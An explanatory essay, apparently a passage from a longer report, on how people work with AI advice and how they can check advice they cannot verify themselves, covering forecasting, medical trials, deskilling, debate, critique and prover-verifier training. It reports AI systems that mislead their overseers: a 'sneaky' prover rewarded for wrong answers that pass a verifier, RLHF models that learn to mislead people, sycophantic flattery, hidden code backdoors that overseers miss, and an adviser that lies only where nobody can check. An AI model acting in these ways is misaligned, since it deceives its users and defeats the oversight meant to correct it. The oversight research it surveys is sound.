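| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Betting market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly lower than that of people without it. The nine who reasoned back and forth did better than the best model, which had an error of 4.6. Ming writes that these nine matched or exceeded the market, but their error of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

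This is a pilot study, and its most striking results come from two groups of nine. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so we can't tell whether their way of working caused their scores. Members of the same team also influenced each other, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. The study still gives a reason to test whether teaching people to question an AI makes them better forecasters.

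Even if AI improves each person's forecast, it could make a crowd less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the danger that many people privately consult one source and make the same mistakes. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has a standard deviation of

σ√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 forecasters each have a typical error of σ and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 0.1σ. Suppose AI cuts each person's error by 40% but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3. The average's error then rises to about 0.33σ, more than three times as large. Real forecasters read the same news and already share some errors, so the loss would be smaller. An organisation that wants several opinions should still collect them before everyone asks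 the same AI.

### Helping a group find common ground

Many decisions depend more on finding something people can accept than on predicting events. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the UK considered divisive political questions, and each person wrote down an opinion. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and picked the one with the best combined ranking. People then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

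Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The system was built on Chinchilla, a 2022 model far weaker than today's, so a current system could probably write better statements.

The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled mediator. People also never spoke to each other directly, so they may have missed the understanding that comes from talking. Most importantly, a statement that everyone likes may be vague or wrong. A council choosing where to build a road has to agree on a route as well as on the importance of good transport.

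The experiment is more encouraging than most because the AI did the drafting, while people supplied the opinions, criticised the draft and judged the result. Each person also knew better than the AI what they could accept.

### Medical decisions

In medicine, AI can outperform doctors without helping them much when they consult it. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 doctors work on written cases with their usual resources, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

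A second trial in 2025 had a better result. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about how they would manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. But they did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone, which scored about the same.

Patients face a different problem, because they may not know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as searching the web. Some model users left out important symptoms, and others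 failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

The models in that trial, including GPT-4o, were well behind the leading ones by the time the results were published. A newer model might ask about symptoms that patients leave out, which could help them more than additional medical knowledge would. But a high score on written cases is poor evidence of how well a model will help a worried person who is describing their own illness.

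The strongest trial result comes from a narrower AI system and a planned division of labour. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI rated the risk in each breast scan. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, instead of the usual two for every scan. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A higher detection rate can include cancers that would never have caused harm, but follow-up found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI's ratings directed radiologists' time to the higher-risk scans, so they benefited without having to settle every disagreement with the AI correctly.

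### A research team against the clock

A team has to decide what to do with everything its AI tools produce. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed three teams, 12 researchers at Microsoft in all, as they tried to write an empirical paper in 100 minutes. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot.

All three teams reported that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have checked those 27 and decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record their decisions. One team stopped using AI for experimental design, a stage where the team could not have recovered from an error.

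Each person also worked in a private conversation with an AI, so colleagues couldn't see the assumptions behind a result. In one team, Claude wrote a summary full of acronyms that the other members didn't understand. Meanwhile, a fully automated system given the same problem produced a complete draft.

The study had no comparison group working without AI, and nobody scored the quality of the drafts. A team with only 100 minutes to write a paper might cut corners even without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee therefore present their findings as hypotheses to test. One is that teams would check more of the AI's work if every member could see it and the team had to approve important claims together.

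A structured way of working with AI doesn't guarantee better results by itself. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, in which some pairs talked through a task and then had AI draft a document from the transcript. These documents scored almost five points lower on a 22-point scale, although differences in timing and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain.

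### Relying on AI too much

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. In the opening example, someone who copied every answer would score 90%, and nobody would notice the over-reliance until the AI was given questions it handled badly. A 2025 trial with 44 doctors tested this by planting errors in some of the advice they received from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All of them had been trained to use AI, so a warning that AI makes mistakes isn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

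Agents make the problem harder because people have to approve actions as well as answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them properly. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to understand, checking them all takes over three hours. A tired reviewer can approve them all in ten minutes without reading them.

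If developers train an agent on approvals given this way, it may also learn to write confident summaries that people approve without checking carefully. This is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report an experiment that demonstrates it.

Several proposals aim to keep reviewers alert. People could record their own view before seeing the AI's, so that it doesn't anchor theirs. An agent could finish a whole piece of work and present all the changes together. An organisation could also plant known errors in the output. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the organisation can estimate that about 40% of similar errors get through, though with so few tests the true figure could easily be 20% or 60%.

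Users may not like the friction. Ming also tested a weak model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Thirty percent of its users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main trial, but users rated it only about 1 or 2 out of 10. A company that competes for customers has little reason to sell such a tool, so an employer or a regulator would probably have to ask for it.

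### Does skill fade?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the rare cases it can't, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI has this effect on doctors. The researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

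The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the earlier rate. AI usually helps doctors find more, so this suggests that the workload or the patients had changed.

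The study covered only 19 doctors, all very experienced, so it is unclear how well the result applies to others. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it.

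Whether lost skill matters depends on what people still need it for. In *AI as IA* (2023), the philosophers Erler and Müller distinguish between improving someone's abilities and giving them a tool that does the work. A calculator gives the right answer without making its user better at arithmetic, and few people mind. But a doctor who supervises an AI still needs skill to recognise its mistakes, and no longer has to practise that skill because the AI does the work. Regularly working without AI could preserve it, but the employer would have to accept slower or worse results during that time.

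### When the AI does better alone

As AI improves, people find it harder to improve on its answers. Suppose the AI in the opening example goes from 90% to 99% accuracy while the person stays at 80%. They now disagree on 206 of every 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 198 of those. For the pair to do better than the AI alone, the person would have to choose the right answer in more than 96% of disagreements. If the person does so in only 80% of them, the pair makes 43 mistakes per 1,000 questions, compared with 10 for the AI alone.

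Those figures give an employer a reason to remove the person, and wages add another. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an economic model by Demirer and colleagues in which a person checks only the last step of each unbroken chain of AI work. Five AI steps done separately need five checks, but five in a row need only one. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time. A company might accept that to save four checks, especially if redoing failed work costs little. In the model, change can also be sudden, because a small improvement in AI may make it worthwhile to reorganise a whole job.

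People may also lose influence over decisions that are still officially theirs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents cause this by giving people more to approve than they can understand. A person might still sign every decision without affecting what happens. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent acts. That difference is real, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence about AI's effect on thinking is early or self-reported.

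*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, and so would people's ability to strike or refuse to co-operate. This could happen without any AI seeking power, through many separate decisions that each look sensible.

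Their argument describes a possible course of events, not a forecast with dates. Laws and elections could still protect people whose work was no longer needed, as they protect pensioners today. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and it is uncertain whether the same protections would last if nobody's work was needed.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

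There are reasons to leave some decisions to people even if they aren't more accurate than AI. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal, ethical and safety reasons, as well as cases in which an AI doesn't share human values. In such cases, what matters is whether AI improves the person's decision, and on average it does.

Judging decisions by their accuracy also assumes that they have correct answers, but no choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one is right for every patient. Even when one answer is better, we often think people are entitled to choose the worse one. A competent adult may refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends. An election gives voters the power to remove a government, and predicting their votes, even perfectly, would not be a substitute for letting them vote.

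Someone can fairly be held responsible for approving an AI's recommendation only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. This makes responsibility a weaker reason for having a person make the final decision than it first appears. We can question an official about a decision and dismiss them for a bad one, which we can't meaningfully do to a program. But if the official had 20 seconds to approve the AI's recommendation, blaming them mostly protects whoever designed the process.

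Keeping people in charge also preserves their ability to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, a problem that tests may not reveal. This protection has drawbacks in ordinary cases, and it is worth having only if people could stop the system and would notice when they needed to.

In the earlier example, giving the person the final say led to 33 extra mistakes per 1,000 questions. Hardly anyone would mind if the questions were about which film to recommend, but if they were about which scans showed cancer, a patient might reasonably want the AI to decide. People can stay in charge without making every judgement themselves. A hospital could let AI read the scans while its doctors set the threshold for further tests, check a random sample and hear appeals. Each patient could still decide what to do about the result.

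## How can people use advice they cannot check?

AI advice is most useful when it draws on knowledge the person lacks, but that is also when the person is least able to judge it. A beginner at chess gains more from a grandmaster's suggestion than from a friend's, but may not understand why the move is good. As AI systems improve, more of their advice will draw on such knowledge, so people will need ways to test it without having that knowledge themselves.

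Some kinds of advice are easier to test than others. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. Experiments can test many claims about the world, if there is time and a failure would do little harm. An adviser's past forecasts give indirect evidence of how accurate its next one will be. If the advice rests on argument alone, as a legal opinion often does, people have to weigh the reasons, and a skilled adviser can make bad reasons look good. Questions of value, such as how much we owe to people not yet born, have no agreed test.

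### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly written by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians can spend months checking one long paper, so they could not keep up by reading them.

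Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can therefore find out whether the theorem is true without considering who wrote the proof or how. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

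If 42% of the 372 problems had Lean proofs, about 216 had only a written argument. If each of those arguments had a 95% chance of being correct, about 11 would be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell which. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might have problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre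 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Errors can spread because some of the results depend on others. One 62-page manuscript claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be a 73% chance that all three were right.

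At the end of November, Infobae still gave the formalised share as 42%, though its overview draws largely on October reports. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the claimed full or partial solutions cover roughly 9% of them.

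### What a formal check leaves open

A Lean proof establishes exactly its opening statement, which may not mean what people think it means. For example, Lean will accept a proof that all whole numbers that are both even and odd are prime, because there are no such numbers. So a person still has to read the statement, even if they never read the proof.

Sometimes this is easy. One of the October results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a trick. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a more extreme case, a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November. A day later,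 independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted every step, although nobody yet understood how the proof worked.

A valid proof can be used to support a misleading claim. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved. If he is right, the announcement could lead people to believe something false even though the checker correctly verified the proof.

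The written explanation can also differ from the checked proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. But a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds would be reading an argument that no computer had checked.

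Formal checking is getting much faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine also reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 small errors in 47 published papers while formalising a vast theorem about symmetry. People may soon be able to demand a machine-checked proof for most mathematical advice, but not for advice on whether to sign a treaty, because nobody can write "this treaty is wise" as a precise statement.

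### Experiments and track records

A farmer who doubts an AI system's advice about a new fertiliser can spread the fertiliser on half a field and compare the harvests, without needing to understand the chemistry. This works when a trial is cheap, quick and safe to repeat. A government deciding whether to go to war can't test the decision on a small scale first.

When people can't check advice, they can look at how often the adviser has been right before. A good record is useful evidence if the new question resembles the old ones and the adviser has no reason to treat it differently. But an adviser that wanted to mislead people could answer a thousand easily checked questions honestly and then lie about one that nobody could check.

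Random audits would make it riskier for an AI system to mislead people. Suppose experts thoroughly investigate 5% of a system's answers, chosen at random after it has given them. A system that misleads people 20 times then has a 64% chance of being caught, while one that does so only once has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Audits therefore protect people better against repeated deception than against a single well-chosen lie.

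### Debate

Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers can't score these methods on questions nobody can answer. To test them, Cotra suggested "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which means choosing tasks where a model knows more than the people judging it but less than experts. The judges do their best with the method, and the experts mark the results.

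Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question. They take turns making short statements and can attack what the other has said. A human judge then picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so over many debates both systems should get better at exposing each other's mistakes.

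The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a hospital's budget covers ten departments, each with ten units, and each unit with ten items. One debater claims that the total is correct, while the other knows that somebody has inflated the price of a scanner. The judge can settle the dispute without reading all 1,000 items, because the honest debater names the department, then the unit, then the scanner, and the judge only has to check one invoice.

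Irving and colleagues showed, by analogy with the theory of computation, that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Without debate, the judge could check only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The program identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

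Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the story they were debating, but the judges could see which of their quotations really came from it. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as the theory predicts if honesty gives a debater an advantage.

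These judges lacked only the text, and a quotation could supply the part they needed. Someone taking advice from a superintelligence may be unable to follow the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI judges. Judges did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see. Results were mixed in tasks such as mathematics, where the judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable. The best evidence for debate therefore comes from cases where the judge lacks information, which is easier to remedy than a lack of ability.

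Debate has since done fairly well on claims that people already disagree about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about topics such as COVID-19. Participants were about 10% more accurate after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI assigned to one side. The sceptics improved too, but by less.

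How well oversight works also depends on how far the judge's ability lags behind the AI's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured this gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind scores about one point in eleven. It estimated that an overseer 400 points behind would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time at finding a backdoor hidden in computer code. Both rates fell as the gap grew.

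Debate also has a weakness that better debaters may not remove. Suppose somebody had added 1% to all 1,000 items in the budget instead of inflating the price of one scanner. The honest debater might know from last year's accounts that the total was too high, but couldn't point to any item that looked wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called a similar difficulty the "obfuscated arguments problem": a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a version of debate that provably avoids this problem under certain conditions. The proof requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in many small claims, so it doesn't cover the padded budget.

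### Critique

In a simpler arrangement, one system does the work, another looks for flaws in it, and a person decides which criticisms are right. This helps because confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's criticisms of it.

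In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI critic on AI-written code in which programmers had hidden bugs and described them. When the bugs were AI's own mistakes, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to comments written by people 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

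False alarms matter because most claims in competent work are true. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and a critic flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It raises 67 flags, of which only 18 are right. This still helps the reader, who can investigate 67 claims instead of 1,000. But the critic misses two false claims, and a reader who can't tell a good objection from a bad one may wrongly change some of the 49 true claims it flagged.

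### Training a system to be checkable

Developers can also train the adviser to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

The training went in rounds. The verifier first learned from solutions that the researchers had already marked. The prover then earned rewards in two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers trained the next verifier on these new solutions, so it got better at rejecting the sneaky ones. Over the rounds, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful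 solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes when they assessed its highly optimised solutions. The model trained to be checkable improved in accuracy by roughly half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax.

Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for advice people can check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who will catch it. Suppose a checkable adviser is right 85% of the time and its user spots two thirds of its errors, so bad advice gets through 5% of the time. Another adviser is right 90% of the time, but its user spots only a fifth of its errors, so bad advice gets through 8% of the time. A company selling advice may still prefer to advertise the 90% accuracy, but the less accurate adviser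 is safer here, as long as the user can get help elsewhere after rejecting its answer.

The October manuscripts suggest that developers haven't so far accepted the trade-off needed to make AI's arguments readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean can compensate for bad writing in mathematics, but there is no equivalent tool for an unreadable argument about economic policy.

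### When persuasion is no longer a sign of truth

Debate, critique and legible explanations all end with a person being convinced or not, so they are useful only if true claims are more convincing than false ones. Let p be the chance that an adviser can convince you of a claim if it is true, and q the chance if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, being convinced multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, being convinced raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 75%. If a more persuasive adviser raises p to 0.99 and q to 0.95, the probability rises only from 50% to 51%, even though you would feel more certain than before.

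*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was already more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading people isn't the same as deceiving them, and the charities may well have deserved the money. But the results show that people can't rely on being better at arguing than AI to protect themselves.

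In an earlier and much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked over 466,000 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, mainly because they packed more information into the conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In Khan's debates, by contrast, more persuasive debaters had helped judges find the truth. This may be because Khan's debaters faced an opponent and a check on their quotations, while the political models faced neither.

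Ordinary training on human ratings can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on people's approval of their answers. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After this training, people accepted the models' wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks.

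Flattery is a special case, in which the system persuades people of what they already want to believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments on personal conflicts, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the system more.

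That preference gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Flattery also makes over-reliance harder to notice, since few people look for a mistake in advice that praises their plan.

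A system built only to predict, like the proposed Scientist AI, might have less incentive to persuade people, but they would still need evidence that it worked as intended.

### Questions without an agreed test

Wei Dai points out that current AI systems lag in philosophy and long-term strategy because data and feedback are scarce in those fields. A foreign minister might face five major decisions in a career. Even years later, nobody knows how a different choice would have turned out, so each decision provides little feedback.

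Philosophy is even harder. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai described one view of philosophy as a debate that never has to end, because someone can always raise a new argument. This is a problem for AI debate, which has to end at some point, because the side that wins when the judge decides after six statements might have lost after eight.

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) is more hopeful. It suggests finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions without known answers. For example, developers could train a system to recognise persuasive techniques that work equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. They could test it on settled questions of history or science, then use it to flag the same techniques in an argument about ethics.

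This should work for some mistakes, such as a misquoted source or a word that changes meaning halfway through an argument, because these are faults in any subject. It won't settle a disagreement about starting points. Two honest and careful advisers could agree on every fact about climate change and still disagree about how much its effects in 200 years should count today.

An adviser can help with such a question without answering it, and people can check some of that help. It could search a person's stated views for contradictions, which the person can then confirm. It could also describe an opposing position, and people who hold that position could say whether the description was fair. Forethought mentions the "ideological Turing test", which a system passes if supporters of a view find its account of that view as convincing as one by a fellow supporter. A voter can learn a lot from an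 adviser that passes this test for both sides of an issue, even if nobody can say which side is right.

### How an adviser could earn trust

Consulting several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. AI models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so they will share some mistakes and the gain will be smaller. Their agreement on a moral question may only reflect the most common view in their training text.

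Published standards for honest reasoning could cover behavior that outsiders can test without knowing the right answer. Suppose 200 people ask an adviser whether a tax reform is a good idea, and half of them mention that they support it. If the adviser endorses the reform to 80 of the 100 supporters but only 30 of the others, it is telling people what they want to hear, whether or not the reform is a good idea. A standard could also require an adviser to state its confidence and name the evidence that would change its conclusion.

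People will also want to know whether a developer has built a bias into its system. Forethought suggests that developers describe the system's training clearly enough for others to look for bias, and that outside auditors confirm the description where trade secrets prevent full publication. A government with its own AI researchers could repeat the key experiments, but most people can't, so they will have to rely on track records or on the word of someone they already trust, such as a consumer group or a political party.

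Starting early allows time to build a track record. Forethought argues that it may also make it easier for people to agree on a method, because they do not yet know which side it will favour. Two parties might accept the same system as a neutral source of forecasts today, but once it predicted that one party's policy would fail, that party would have a reason to call it unreliable. On many questions it is already too late to agree in advance, because anyone can ask today's systems and see which side their answers support.
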